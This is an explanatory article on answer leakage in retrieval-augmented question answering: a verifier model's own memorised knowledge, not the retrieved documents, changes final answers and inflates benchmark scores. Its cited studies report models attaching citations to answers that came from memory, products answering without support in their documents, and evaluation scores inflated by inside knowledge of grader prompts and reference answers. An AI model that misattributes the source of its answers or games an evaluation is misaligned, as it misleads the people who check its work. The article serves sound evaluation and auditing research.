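# Answer leakage from LLM verifiers: how a checking model's own knowledge changes benchmark results

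## What answer leakage from a verifier is

Answer leakage from a verifier is a mistake about why a question-answering system scored better on a test. In many of these systems, one large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) drafts an answer and a second checks it, often against documents the system has looked up. If the second model can produce the answer from its training alone, it can replace the draft with that answer. The test score then goes up, and readers are likely to credit the documents or the checking for an improvement that came from the second model's training.

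The problem comes up mostly in medicine, where developers often build such systems and large models can already answer many test questions. Few studies examine it directly, and most of the relevant evidence concerns related cases, such as models that write answers from documents or grade finished answers.

### The pipeline and its score

In a typical system, a retriever uses the question to search a collection, such as Wikipedia or a set of medical abstracts, and picks passages from it. A generator, the language model whose answer is under test, reads the question and the passages and drafts an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) gave this arrangement its name, usually shortened to RAG. A verifier then receives the question, the passages and the draft, and its output determines whether the draft is kept. The benchmark scores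 only the final answer.

*Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the steps. For a question x and a knowledge base K, the retriever returns a passage k = Retriever(x, K), and the generator returns a draft ŷ = LM(x, k). The verifier, a small model trained for the job, takes x, k, ŷ and an instruction, and returns one of three letters. A means that the passage does not help with the question, B means that the draft is not based on the passage, and C covers everything else. The system fetches a different passage after an A and drafts again after a B, up to a set number of tries. This verifier never writes an answer itself. Other verifiers choose among several drafts or replace the draft with their own answer.

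Papers also call the verifier a validator, critic, decision maker or judge, though "judge" more often means a model that grades finished answers for the benchmark. Unlike a verifier, that kind of model is outside the system being tested and cannot change its answers.

Medical benchmarks with short answers often use exact match (EM), the share of answers whose normalised text equals an accepted reference answer. Taktashov, Biziukova and colleagues (2026), in *MedHopper*, describe a medical system with a retriever, a generator, a set of validators and a loop that rewrites failed searches. They give the formula as

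EM = (1/N) Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

where N is the number of questions, âᵢ is the system's normalised answer to question i, aᵢ is the reference answer, and the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Their benchmark, MedHopQA, allows answers of at most three words. Its normalisation lower-cases the text, removes punctuation and maps synonyms onto one another. The documents appear nowhere in the formula, so an answer read off a passage and the same answer recalled from training both count as 1.

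### What a model can answer without documents

Parametric knowledge is the information a model can produce from its trained weights (its parameters) with no documents in its input. Researchers measure it with closed-book question answering, a term from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts et al., 2020). Roberts and colleagues gave models only the question, so any correct answer had to come from the parameters, and in early runs accuracy improved with model size. *NanoKnow* (2026) found the same trend in a family of small open models. It also found that supplying a passage with the answer helped every model, though the relative improvement was smaller for the larger ones.

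A large verifier paired with a small generator will tend to know answers that the generator does not. On the MedHopQA leaderboard, MedHopper, which runs on a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 55.0 with retrieval, reranking and validation all switched on. The organisers' baseline, OpenAI's older GPT-4o with a simple prompt and no worked examples, scored 59.1. If MedHopper's developers had used GPT-4o as a verifier and let it rewrite answers, the score could well have risen even if the retrieved passages contributed nothing to the corrections.

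### A correct answer that the passage did not contain

Suppose a benchmark asks which chromosome carries the gene behind catecholaminergic polymorphic ventricular tachycardia type 1, an inherited disorder in which exercise or strong emotion can trigger dangerous heart rhythms. The retriever returns a passage about the disorder that names the gene, RYR2, but does not give its location. The generator answers 19, which is wrong but plausible, because the related gene RYR1 is on chromosome 19. The verifier reads the question, the passage and the draft answer, and changes the answer to 1.

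RYR2 is on chromosome 1, and exact match counts the answer as correct. But the passage did not mention a chromosome. The verifier used knowledge from its training to get from "RYR2" to "1". A developer who compares the scores before and after verification sees one more correct answer, and may well report that checking against the literature fixed an error.

The case is invented, but MedHopQA contains a question much like it. Taktashov and colleagues report that their full system answered "Chromosome 19" when asked about a ryanodine receptor gene (the family that includes RYR1 and RYR2), but the correct location was on chromosome 1. Two variants, which kept 10 and 30 passages instead of 20, answered correctly. We can't tell from the EM score alone whether those variants found the location in a passage or the model recalled it.

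Answer leakage occurs when a verifier's parametric knowledge determines the final answer but the result is credited to verification or retrieval. If a developer reports that a second, more knowledgeable model raised the score, the system is stronger but nothing has leaked. An evidence-based correction, by contrast, is a change of answer that happens because the supplied documents support the new answer. If the passage had placed RYR2 on chromosome 1, the same edit might have been an evidence-based correction, although a verifier that already knew the location might have made it anyway.

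The closest published precedent for this definition is in *SKiM-GPT* (Freeman, Millikin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system where a language model reads retrieved abstracts and scores a biomedical hypothesis from −2 (strongly refuted) to +2 (strongly supported). The researchers use "parametric-knowledge leakage" for the model's undesired reliance on its internal memory instead of the abstracts. To test for it, they asked the model whether each of 20 approved breast cancer drugs improves patient outcomes. With no abstracts, the median score was +2. When they supplied invented abstracts, the model endorsed whichever hypothesis the abstracts favoured, including that the drugs do not work.

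Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, found something similar with three commercial models that classified cancer trials as positive or negative. When the outcome reported in each abstract was reversed, the models followed the edited text with 96 to 99% accuracy. Neither study involved a verifier correcting another model's draft, but both are good evidence that current models usually follow a text that plainly states an answer. They offer less reassurance about the RYR2 passage, which does not address the point in question. When Windisch supplied only the trials' titles, the models still classified 79 to 88% of them correctly, perhaps partly from hints in the titles and partly from having seen the trials in training.

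A verifier can also leak answers while following its instructions exactly. The prompt in *MemFlow* (2026) is strict as written. The verifier must answer only yes or no to whether the retrieved context supports the candidate answer or whether the answer can reasonably be inferred from it. By contrast, the medical prompt in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) instructs the model to use the passages "combined with your own medical knowledge". That prompt is for answering questions, not checking drafts, but a verifier with the same wording would be following its instructions if it changed 19 to 1. The mistake would be to later attribute that change to the documents.

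### Why the cause of a gain matters

If a verifier turns 80 wrong drafts into right answers and 20 right drafts into wrong ones on a test of 1,000 questions, EM rises by (80 − 20)/1,000, or 6 percentage points. The system does answer more of these questions correctly with the verifier, but the gain would be the same whether the 80 corrections all rested on the passages or all on the verifier's memory. Taktashov and colleagues make a related point about RAG systems in general, that developers need error analysis and ablation (rerunning the system with one component removed or changed) to attribute an improvement to retrieval or control logic and not merely to the behaviour of a judging model.

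Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, show how well an accuracy score can hide leakage. They call any answer without support in the system's document collection a "grounding violation", even if the answer is right, and they call the usual mechanism "parametric leakage". They put 1,000 factual questions to three commercial RAG products, one of them from their own company, CustomGPT.ai. All three products were 97 to 98% correct on the questions they answered. For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the collection did not contain the answer. Each of these was asked three times, and the Gemini product answered 53 times out of 54, while the CustomGPT.ai product answered 9 times. Of the Gemini product's 53 answers, 33 were right and 20 were wrong. An ordinary accuracy score would count the 33 as successes. The study tested whole products and did not isolate a verifier, but the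 same scoring problem applies to verifiers.

Answer leakage matters little if the deployed system will face public, well-documented questions like those in the test, because a gain from the verifier's memory should then carry over about as well as a gain from retrieval. It matters more when the real questions differ from the test questions in what a model could have learned about them. No public model has trained on a hospital's unpublished protocols. A model also can't have learned from documents newer than itself, since, as Baek and colleagues note, its knowledge stays fixed unless somebody trains it further. Rare conditions are a less clear case. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) cites earlier work in which memory was enough for popular subjects and failed for rare ones, but memory depends on how much has been written about a condition, not how many patients have it.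 The disorder in the example affects roughly one person in 10,000, yet any gene database lists the location of RYR2.

According to do Rosario and colleagues, a product that answers from memory on public facts will fabricate answers on collections about which it remembers nothing correct. This is plausible, and the 20 wrong answers are consistent with it, but their test used only public facts. A developer would have to measure how much a verifier's gain shrinks on private documents by testing it on those documents.

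Leakage also affects people who want to check the answer. Abbas and colleagues distinguish whether a passage supports a claim from where the claim came from. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false value and looked for cases where a generator still gave the original value, which could only have come from its memory. In the four larger models they tested, 89 to 100% of those answers included a citation, about the same rate as answers that did come from the passages. They studied generators, but if verifiers behave the same way, the corrected answer in the example could cite the RYR2 passage, and a doctor who checked that passage would find no chromosome mentioned.

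### Other problems that share the name

The term "answer leakage" does not have a settled meaning. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), it is the point at which a reasoning text passed from one model to another first states the correct final answer. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), it means that a hint for a mathematics problem gives away the solution. Four other problems come up in discussions of verifier leakage and are easy to confuse with it.

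The presence of test questions in a model's training data is usually called contamination or data leakage. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* checks for it by generating 50 answers to each prompt and flagging prompts where too many answers match the model's default answer almost word for word, a sign of memorised text. A verifier can know an answer through contamination, but it can also learn where the RYR2 gene is from a genetics textbook without having seen the benchmark. A clean contamination check therefore does not rule out leakage from the verifier.

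Two more of the four arise when confidential parts of the evaluation leak. The system under test may receive the reference answers, or its builders may know the prompts that the grading model will use. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated both with a system that writes long reports. The grader checked each report for "nuggets", question-and-answer pairs that human assessors had written by hand. Giving the system the nuggets raised measured nugget coverage by 44 to 59%. Filtering its sentences with the grader's own citation prompt raised the citation score by 18 to 20%. With both kinds of inside knowledge, the scores reached 0.97 to 0.99, which Dietz and colleagues say they do not regard as real achievements. Keeping nuggets and prompts secret guards against this kind of inflation, but not against leakage from a verifier's own knowledge of a subject such as genetics.

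Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, use "knowledge leakage" for benchmark questions that a model can answer without retrieval. They say these questions make up more than half of some widely used test sets, and that the share grows as benchmarks age because developers reuse the questions in training and later models absorb them. Lucky guesses aside, a verifier can leak an answer from memory only if it knows the answer. The verifier's knowledge has to be considered separately from the generator's, because a question that a small generator cannot answer without documents may be easy for the larger model that checks it. The verifier also needs a way to pass the answer on. One that can return only the letters A, B or C, like the one Baek and colleagues trained, cannot write "chromosome 1" into the output, though it can still reject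 "19" and make the generator try again.

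## Tracing how a verifier's knowledge can reach the final answer

A verifier's knowledge can change the final answer only through verifier output that another part of the system uses. An audit should therefore start by listing everything the verifier sees, everything it may output, and who or what reads each output. The auditor should work from the code and the logged prompts, because a diagram may show one arrow marked "feedback" where the program passes on several pieces of text.

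The verifier's inputs usually include the question, the passages and the draft, and sometimes the answer options or the drafts rejected so far. A verifier that sees the question can try to answer it from memory, regardless of its prompt. Its output may include unplanned text. Suppose the verifier in the RYR2 example should reply yes or no, but replies "No, RYR2 is on chromosome 1". The location doesn't reach the generator if the program keeps only the first word, but pasting the whole reply into the generator's next prompt gives the generator the answer.

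*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) studies models that check computer programs. Its verifier returns a verdict, a diagnosis of the bug, and a small program that generates an input on which the code should fail. The researchers varied which of these outputs the solver (the model repairing the code) could see. They always showed the verdict because it also determines when the loop stops, so it would have affected the process even if the solver could not see it.

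A verifier's knowledge can reach the final answer in six ways. The verifier can reject drafts until the generator finds the right answer, choose among several candidates, write criticism that names or narrows down the answer, rewrite the answer, answer directly when it accepts no candidate, or write a summary or search query that already contains the answer. One system may allow several of these.

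### Rejecting drafts until one is right

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes an accept-or-reject loop. A model writes a solution, then a critique that ends in "Correct" or "Incorrect". After an "Incorrect", the model tries again, and after eight attempts the system returns the last solution. A verifier in such a loop can pass knowledge to the final answer without supplying an answer of its own, because every justified rejection rules out a wrong answer, and a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers to rule out.

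Take a question with four options and a generator that guesses at random but never repeats a rejected option. The verifier knows the answer with probability k. If it knows, it rejects wrong drafts and accepts the right one, and if it doesn't, it accepts anything. The generator has r retries, with r at most 3. On a question the verifier knows, the generator can work through r + 1 different options, and the right one is among them with probability (r + 1)/4. On any other question the first guess stands, and it is right a quarter of the time. So

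accuracy = k(r + 1)/4 + (1 − k)/4 = (1 + kr)/4

For k = 0.6, accuracy rises from 25% with no retries to 40% with one, 55% with two and 70% with three. This system has no documents, so the whole 45-percentage-point gain comes from the verifier's memory.

With m options the formula becomes (1 + kr)/m, for up to m − 1 retries. A yes-or-no question is the extreme case because one justified rejection reveals the answer, and a verifier with k = 0.6 raises a guessing generator's accuracy from 50% to 80%. *ClaimScope* (2026), which tests whether models can tell valid mathematical claims from invalid ones, has a real example of a message that implies the verdict. Its checker never copies the reference verdict into the message that the model reads before revising. It still sent the message "verified refutation" on 15 of 72 drafts, all of which concerned invalid claims. The checker had verified a refutation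 each time, but a verifier that simply remembered which claims were false could send the same message.

Rejection leaks less on open-ended questions, because ruling out one answer leaves many others. If the generator picks at random among the 24 different human chromosomes, three retries with k = 0.6 raise accuracy only from 4.2% to 11.7%. But real generators don't pick at random. If the generator's first choice is "19" and its second is the correct answer, "1", a single rejection is enough. The amount of leakage therefore depends on how many answers the generator is likely to give, which may be far fewer than the number of possible answers.

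### What true labels did for self-correction

Early work on self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answers, had a stronger version of this problem. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some earlier gains depended on using the benchmark's true labels to decide when to stop revising. They repeated the procedure with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With the labels and at most two rounds of revision, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the labels, it fell to 41.8% after two rounds.

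Huang and colleagues also calculated the accuracy they would get by replacing the model's revisions with random guesses among the remaining options, while still using the labels to decide when to stop. For GPT-3.5, guessing gave 87.9% after two rounds, nearly as good as the model's own revisions. For GPT-4, guessing gave 91.0%, compared with 85.5% for the model's own revisions.

The retry formula extends to this case. If the generator starts with accuracy a on questions with m options, and k is now the probability that the verifier recognises a wrong draft as wrong, then r retries bring accuracy to

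a + (1 − a)kr/(m − 1)

With k = 1, a = 0.758, r = 2 and m = 5, this gives the same 87.9%. The gain is proportional to k, so a knowledgeable verifier has part of the effect of the true labels. At k = 0.6, it would add 7.3 points, compared with 12.1 from the labels. An auditor should estimate k on the questions the generator gets wrong. The verifier's accuracy on the whole test may be much higher than k, because the two models are likely to find the same questions easy.

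The labels also helped on open-ended questions. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, GPT-4's exact-match score without documents rose from 49% to 59% with the labels and fell to 43% without them. The sample is small, but the 10-point rise suggests that bare rejection may not be harmless when answers are free text.

Later work has tested how well generators use a rejection that doesn't give the correct answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models 709 four-option mathematics questions. Accuracy barely changed when the models reconsidered their answers without feedback. In another condition, the researchers told each model only whether its first answer was right. A model that ruled out its wrong answer and guessed among the other three would correct 33.3% of its errors on average. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%,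 Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 33%, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17% each.

The formula therefore fits some generators better than others. With k = 1 and one retry, it predicts 86.7% for GPT-4o, close to the 86.5% that Tao and colleagues measured, but for Llama it predicts 85.1% and they measured 81.6%. Telling the models that an answer was right also helped. They kept such answers at least 97% of the time, and for the weaker models, this protection of correct answers was the main benefit of the signal.

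In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a model, after learning that its answer was wrong, looked for the first faulty step in its reasoning and started again from there. When true labels decided which answers to send back, they reported gains of 15 to 31% across models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. When the models judged their own answers instead, the procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. Unlike the verifier in the formula, real verifiers also reject correct drafts.

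The negative result from 2023 may not hold for current models. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that large-scale reinforcement learning has since produced models that check their own reasoning spontaneously. Training can also make generators better at using a rejection. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained models using only messages such as "Let's try again" after wrong answers, and accuracy over several turns improved by up to 14%. A generator trained this way would probably benefit more from a knowledgeable verifier's rejections, even if the verifier stayed the same.

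### Choosing among candidates

When a verifier picks one of several drafts from the generator, it can use its own knowledge to recognise the right answer. If the drafts are the four options of a multiple-choice question, picking one is the same task as answering the question. If the verifier knows the answer with probability k = 0.6 and otherwise picks at random, accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 70%, the same as with three retries.

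When the drafts are independent guesses, some will repeat. The chance that at least one of n drafts is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the accuracy of a single draft. For four guesses at p = 0.25, this is 68%, and the verifier brings final accuracy to about 51%. Selection can't raise accuracy above the share of questions with at least one correct draft. That share may be low on open-ended questions. If every draft puts a gene on the wrong chromosome, the verifier can't select "chromosome 1", even if it would have given that answer itself.

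An auditor should also check whether the verifier outputs only its choice. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a verifier scored two candidate solutions to competition mathematics problems, and another model, given the verifier's reasoning, then wrote the final answer. This system combines selection with written criticism, and its final answer can differ from both candidates. On the 2025 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 65% to 71% when GPT-OSS-20B wrote the final answer, but only from 67% to 68% when Qwen3-8B did.

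### Criticism that names or narrows the answer

Written criticism can reveal some or all of the correct answer as well as reject a wrong one. "The passage does not give a location for RYR2" only comments on the evidence, while "RYR2 is on chromosome 1, not 19" states the answer. Other criticisms give hints. "You have confused RYR2 with a related gene" makes 19 less likely, and "consider the largest human chromosome" identifies chromosome 1 without naming it. Searching the logs for the correct answer would miss that last hint.

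Detailed criticism doesn't always add much to a plain rejection. *GraphInstruct* (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to construct graphs (networks of nodes and links) that met a set of constraints, with a program checking each attempt. The quality score was 0.749 with retries but no checking, 0.795 when the program reported only whether the attempt had passed, and 0.810 when it also reported which constraints were broken and how. The pass-or-fail result alone therefore produced 75% of the gain. But the program reported only measured facts about the attempt and had no stored solution that could leak. When the answer is a short fact, one sentence from a knowledgeable verifier can contain the whole solution.

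*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) describes a three-stage system. The first stage proposes an answer, the second comments on whether and why it is correct, and the third makes the final decision. The second stage can also propose its own answer, and Candussio compares that answer with the final one to find out whether the third stage is needed. The same comparison is useful in an audit, because if the two answers nearly always match, the generator may be doing little more than copying the critic. In Candussio's system one model runs all three stages, so the critic has no knowledge that the generator lacks. The comparison would be more revealing where a large model criticises a small one.

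Some generators do not use good criticism, so an answer stated in it will not always reach the final output. *Feedback Friction* (2025) finds that models resist incorporating external feedback, and the researchers could not fully explain or remove the effect.

Evaluations of critics can make the problem worse. *RealCritic* (2025) argues that a criticism should count as good if it leads to a better correction, because a critic can reach the right verdict with poor analysis. This is a reasonable test of whether criticism is useful, but a critic can score well by simply stating the right answer unless the evaluator guards against that. A developer who uses this measure to choose a verifier may therefore choose the one that leaks most.

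### Rewriting the answer or answering in the generator's place

If the verifier may rewrite the draft, it can insert an answer it knows even if the generator never produced it. It replaces "19" with "1", and the benchmark scores the replacement. The table compares this route with the narrower ones, for k = 0.6 and a generator that guesses at random. When the verifier doesn't know the answer, the generator's guess stands.

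| What the verifier contributes | Four options | 24 chromosomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 4.2% |
| One rejection | 40% | 6.7% |
| Up to three rejections, or a choice among four different candidates | 70% | 11.7% |
| The answer itself, which the system adopts | 70% | 61.7% |

Three rejections leak as much about the answer as a rewrite does on the four-option question, but on the open-ended chromosome question a rewrite leaks about five times as much as three rejections. Auditors of open-ended benchmarks should therefore look first at the text the verifier writes.

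A verifier's rewrite can raise the score without drawing on the verifier's knowledge of the subject. For example, a verifier may shorten "the gene lies on chromosome 1" to "chromosome 1", which may then count as correct under exact match when the longer answer did not. Researchers can distinguish such format changes from changes in content by logging the answer before and after each rewrite.

Some systems let the verifier give its own answer as a fallback, only when it has accepted none of the candidates. How often this happens depends on how strict the verifier is. A verifier that rejects every candidate ends up answering every question itself. If the verifier knows more than the generator, a stricter acceptance rule will tend to raise the score because more questions go to the stronger model, and the developer may credit the improvement to careful checking. The logs should record how many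 final answers came from the fallback and how many of those were right. One published medical system, discussed later, has a decision maker that can answer from memory in this way.

### Writing the evidence that the generator reads

A verifier can also add its own knowledge before the generator writes a draft. Suppose it reads the passage about RYR2, which gives no location, and writes a summary for the generator: "The disorder results from mutations in RYR2, on chromosome 1." The generator copies the location from the summary. If the verifier then checks the draft against its own summary, it finds the claim supported. Replacing the generator with one that never uses its own memory would not reveal the problem either, because the location is in the text the generator received. Only a comparison with the original passages shows that the location came from somewhere else.

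Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues (2025), in *VeReaFine*, describe a medical system in which the verifier controls what the generator reads. The generator is a general model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier is a model with 8 billion parameters built for medical reasoning. The system works as follows:

1. A retriever fetches ten passages and reranks them.
2. The verifier picks out the relevant ones and adds them to a pool called the "ground-truth" context. If the pool is insufficient, the verifier writes a new search query for the missing evidence. This can happen up to three times.
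3. The generator drafts an answer from the pool.
4. The verifier labels each claim in the draft as supported or unsupported, and the generator revises the draft using the list of unsupported claims.

The paper describes the second step in two ways, which allow different amounts of leakage. According to the abstract, the verifier extracts a concise context from the retrieved data, but in the algorithm it selects whole passages. A verifier that only selects passages cannot add a fact that none of them contains, although its knowledge may still influence which ones it keeps. If it writes the extract itself, it can add such a fact from memory, and that fact would then be labeled "ground truth".

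On the short-answer questions of a clinical test set, the system scored 0.269 on a measure of recall, compared with 0.168 for the same generator without the verification loop. Phasook and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare their system with RAG without a verifier, because the shared task allowed only three submissions. The gain therefore combines the effects of the documents, the verifier's selection of them and the medical model's existing knowledge. These results don't establish whether the verifier leaked answers.

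### Writing a search query that contains the answer

A search query can also contain the answer. If the verifier searches for "RYR2 chromosome 1" rather than "RYR2 location", the retriever is more likely to find a passage that places the gene on chromosome 1. The verifier's memory has then improved the retrieval score.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, studied this effect in fact-checking. They tested models that write queries rather than verifiers, but a verifier that writes queries could have the same effect. In both methods they used, a model writes a passage about a claim, and the passage is then used in the search. Query2doc adds the passage to the claim and searches by matching words. HyDE converts the passage and the claim into numerical vectors, averages them and searches for documents with similar vectors. The developers of such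 methods assume that the passage can help even if it contains errors, because it resembles the documents that the search should find. Yoon and colleagues asked whether the models were instead reproducing evidence they had already learned.

The experiments covered seven models and three benchmarks, whose claims are checked against Wikipedia, scientific abstracts or web documents. GPT-4o-mini compared every sentence of each generated passage with the gold evidence, which human annotators had linked to the claim. A claim counted as matched if the gold evidence entailed at least one of those sentences. Between 28% and 84% of claims were matched, depending on the model, method and benchmark.

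The table gives results with GPT-4o-mini as the query writer. Recall here is the share of gold evidence that appears in the first five search results.

| Search method and benchmark | Claim alone, all claims | With generated passage, all claims | Matched claims | Unmatched claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query2doc, FEVER (Wikipedia) | 31.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 23.8% |
| Query2doc, SciFact (abstracts) | 51.2% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
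| HyDE, FEVER (Wikipedia) | 26.8% | 37.3% | 40.0% | 23.4% |
| HyDE, SciFact (abstracts) | 55.1% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 50.8% |

The generated passages helped consistently only where they contained sentences that the gold evidence entailed. On unmatched claims, recall was usually below the baseline, though HyDE with Gemini 1.5 Flash was one exception on both benchmarks. But the baseline covers all claims, and the unmatched ones may be harder for any search method. To show that the generated passages did harm there, the researchers would have needed to run the plain search on the unmatched claims alone. They also say they have not established a causal link between leaked training data and what the models wrote.

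Leakage through a query is milder than leakage through a summary if the generator sees only the documents and not the query, because the final answer can then rest on a real passage that a doctor could check. The score may still overstate how well the system would find evidence on a subject outside the query writer's knowledge. A query containing an incorrectly recalled fact can also retrieve the wrong passages. For example, a search for "RYR2 chromosome 19" may well return passages about RYR1.

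## Testing whether a verifier follows the evidence or its own beliefs

A developer can test a verifier before connecting it to a generator by giving it passages paired with draft answers. Some passages should contradict the verifier's belief, meaning the answer it gives to the same question without documents. When the passage and the belief agree, a correct verdict could come from either one, so the developer needs cases where they disagree to tell which one the verifier follows.

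Take the RYR2 question again, and suppose the verifier knows that the gene is on chromosome 1. The developer prepares three versions of the passage and shows each version to the verifier twice, once with the draft "1" and once with the draft "19". The verifier has to decide whether the passage supports the draft. A verifier that follows the text would return these verdicts:

| Passage | Draft "1" | Draft "19" |
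|---|---|---|
| Places RYR2 on chromosome 1 | supported | not supported |
| Places RYR2 on chromosome 19 | not supported | supported |
| Gives no location | not supported | not supported |

A verifier that relies only on memory would always accept "1" and reject "19", getting both verdicts right in the top row, both wrong in the middle row, and one right in the bottom row. A more cautious verifier might accept a draft only when the passage and its memory both support it. Its only mistake in the table would be rejecting "19" when the passage places the gene there. An overall average would hide these differences, so it is better to report each cell separately. The bottom row matters most for leakage, because a verifier that accepts "1" there is accepting a fact that the passage doesn't contain.

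Each edit has to change every mention of the fact. If the gene's location appears three times in a passage and the developer changes only two of them, the passage contradicts itself and no verdict is clearly right. The precision of the result depends on the number of pairs. With 200 pairs in a cell and a verifier that follows the text 90% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

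### Judges with a false answer key

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the one in the top two rows of the table, but with judges instead of verifiers and a reference answer instead of a passage. The judges were thirteen models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The test used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA.

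For each question, the researchers made a false answer to replace the original reference answer. In a "random swap", the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, the number of University of California campuses changed from 10 to 126. In a "plausible swap", GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. They kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges thought the false answer was right.

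They then generated two candidate answers in full sentences, one matching each reference. This gives four pairings per question:

- original reference, original answer: the judge should mark it correct
- original reference, swapped answer: incorrect
- swapped reference, original answer: incorrect
- swapped reference, swapped answer: correct

The accuracy for one type of reference covers both candidates on all N questions:

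ACC(reference) = (number of right verdicts with that reference) / 2N

The main measure is the gap ACC(original) − ACC(swapped). A judge that only compares the candidate with the reference would have a gap near zero, since the comparison is equally easy in both conditions.

Most of the gaps were far from zero. The largest were with random swaps on SciQ, a set of school science questions. The table shows five of the judges in that condition, and the last two columns break down their verdicts with the false reference.

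| Judge | Gap in points | Accepted the false answer that matched the reference | Rejected the true answer that contradicted the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 40.0 | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 13.8 | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

With false references, GPT-4o rejected about 86% of the candidates whether or not they matched the reference. This consistent rejection, rather than guessing, put its accuracy at 49.8%. It behaved much like the cautious verifier, which requires the text and its memory to agree. Qwen-3-4B-think, a small model trained to reason before answering, had a similar overall accuracy because it accepted nearly all the false answers that matched the reference but also 76% of the true answers that contradicted it. Llama-3.3-70B was wrong more often than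 right on both kinds of answer.

In a pipeline, a verifier like GPT-4o would reject drafts that the documents support whenever it disagreed with the documents, and a retry loop would then push the generator towards another answer. A verifier like Qwen-3-4B-think would approve a remembered answer that the documents contradict, and the log would record it as verified.

GPT-5 did well throughout, dropping by at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. GPT-4o and GPT-5 come from the same company, but a developer who replaced one with the other would get a verifier with a very different weakness. The newest judge in the study dates from August 2025, so the study's results cannot replace a test of the verifier actually in use.

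### Evidence that beliefs cause the errors

A judge could also do badly with false references because the pairs are strange and confuse it. To control for this, Lee and colleagues found questions that each judge answered differently from the original reference, and used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap almost disappeared, so the judges could evidently handle a substituted reference when they agreed with it.

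The control supports the researchers' explanation, but imperfectly. On these questions, the original reference contradicts the judge's belief, so a judge that always followed its beliefs should do worse with that reference, making the gap negative rather than zero. Perhaps models are less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Some of the disagreements were also slight. For example, the dataset called the separation of church and state "separationism", while GPT-4o called it "secularism".

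Other results fit the idea that firmly held beliefs distort a judge's verdicts the most. For questions about people, the researchers used either very famous or very obscure people as the false answer, and every judge had larger gaps with the famous ones. For example, a model that knows a lot about Dwayne Johnson has good reason to reject the claim that he played the Elephant Man. On FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change, the gaps were smallest for fast-changing facts, about which a model is likely to have weaker beliefs. Random swaps generally produced larger gaps than plausible ones. For GPT-4o on SciQ, the gap was 48.7 points with random swaps and 22.0 with plausible swaps.

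Larger models did not do consistently better. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap for Qwen-2.5 grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. For Llama-3.1, it shrank from 48.0 at 8 billion to 41.1 at 70 billion. Training a model to reason helped more, at least at the larger size. It reduced the gap from 49.3 points to 13.8 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3, but only from 44.3 to 40.0 for the 4-billion-parameter version.

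The researchers also tried to fix the problem with prompts, using GPT-4o. These are its gaps on SciQ:

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 |

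Simply telling the verifier to rely on the reference helped somewhat. Asking it to reason step by step narrowed the gap for plausible swaps but greatly widened it for random ones on SciQ. The researchers read 50 cases that GPT-4o graded correctly with the standard prompt but wrongly when it reasoned first. In all 50, GPT-4o used outside knowledge in its written reasoning to override the reference. The researchers chose these cases because the grading had gone wrong, so the cases show how the errors happened but not how common they are.

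These gaps are not leakage rates for verifiers. A bare reference that names the wrong person gives a model little evidence against its own answer, but a retrieved passage usually includes supporting detail, as did the altered trial abstracts that models nearly always followed in Windisch's study. Lee and colleagues also had no condition equivalent to the passage that gives no location, and a developer who copies their design should add one.

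### Taking the evidence away

A simpler test requires no edited passages. The developer runs the verifier on the same claims with and without the evidence and compares the scores. If the scores are about equal, the test set cannot show that the verifier uses the evidence.

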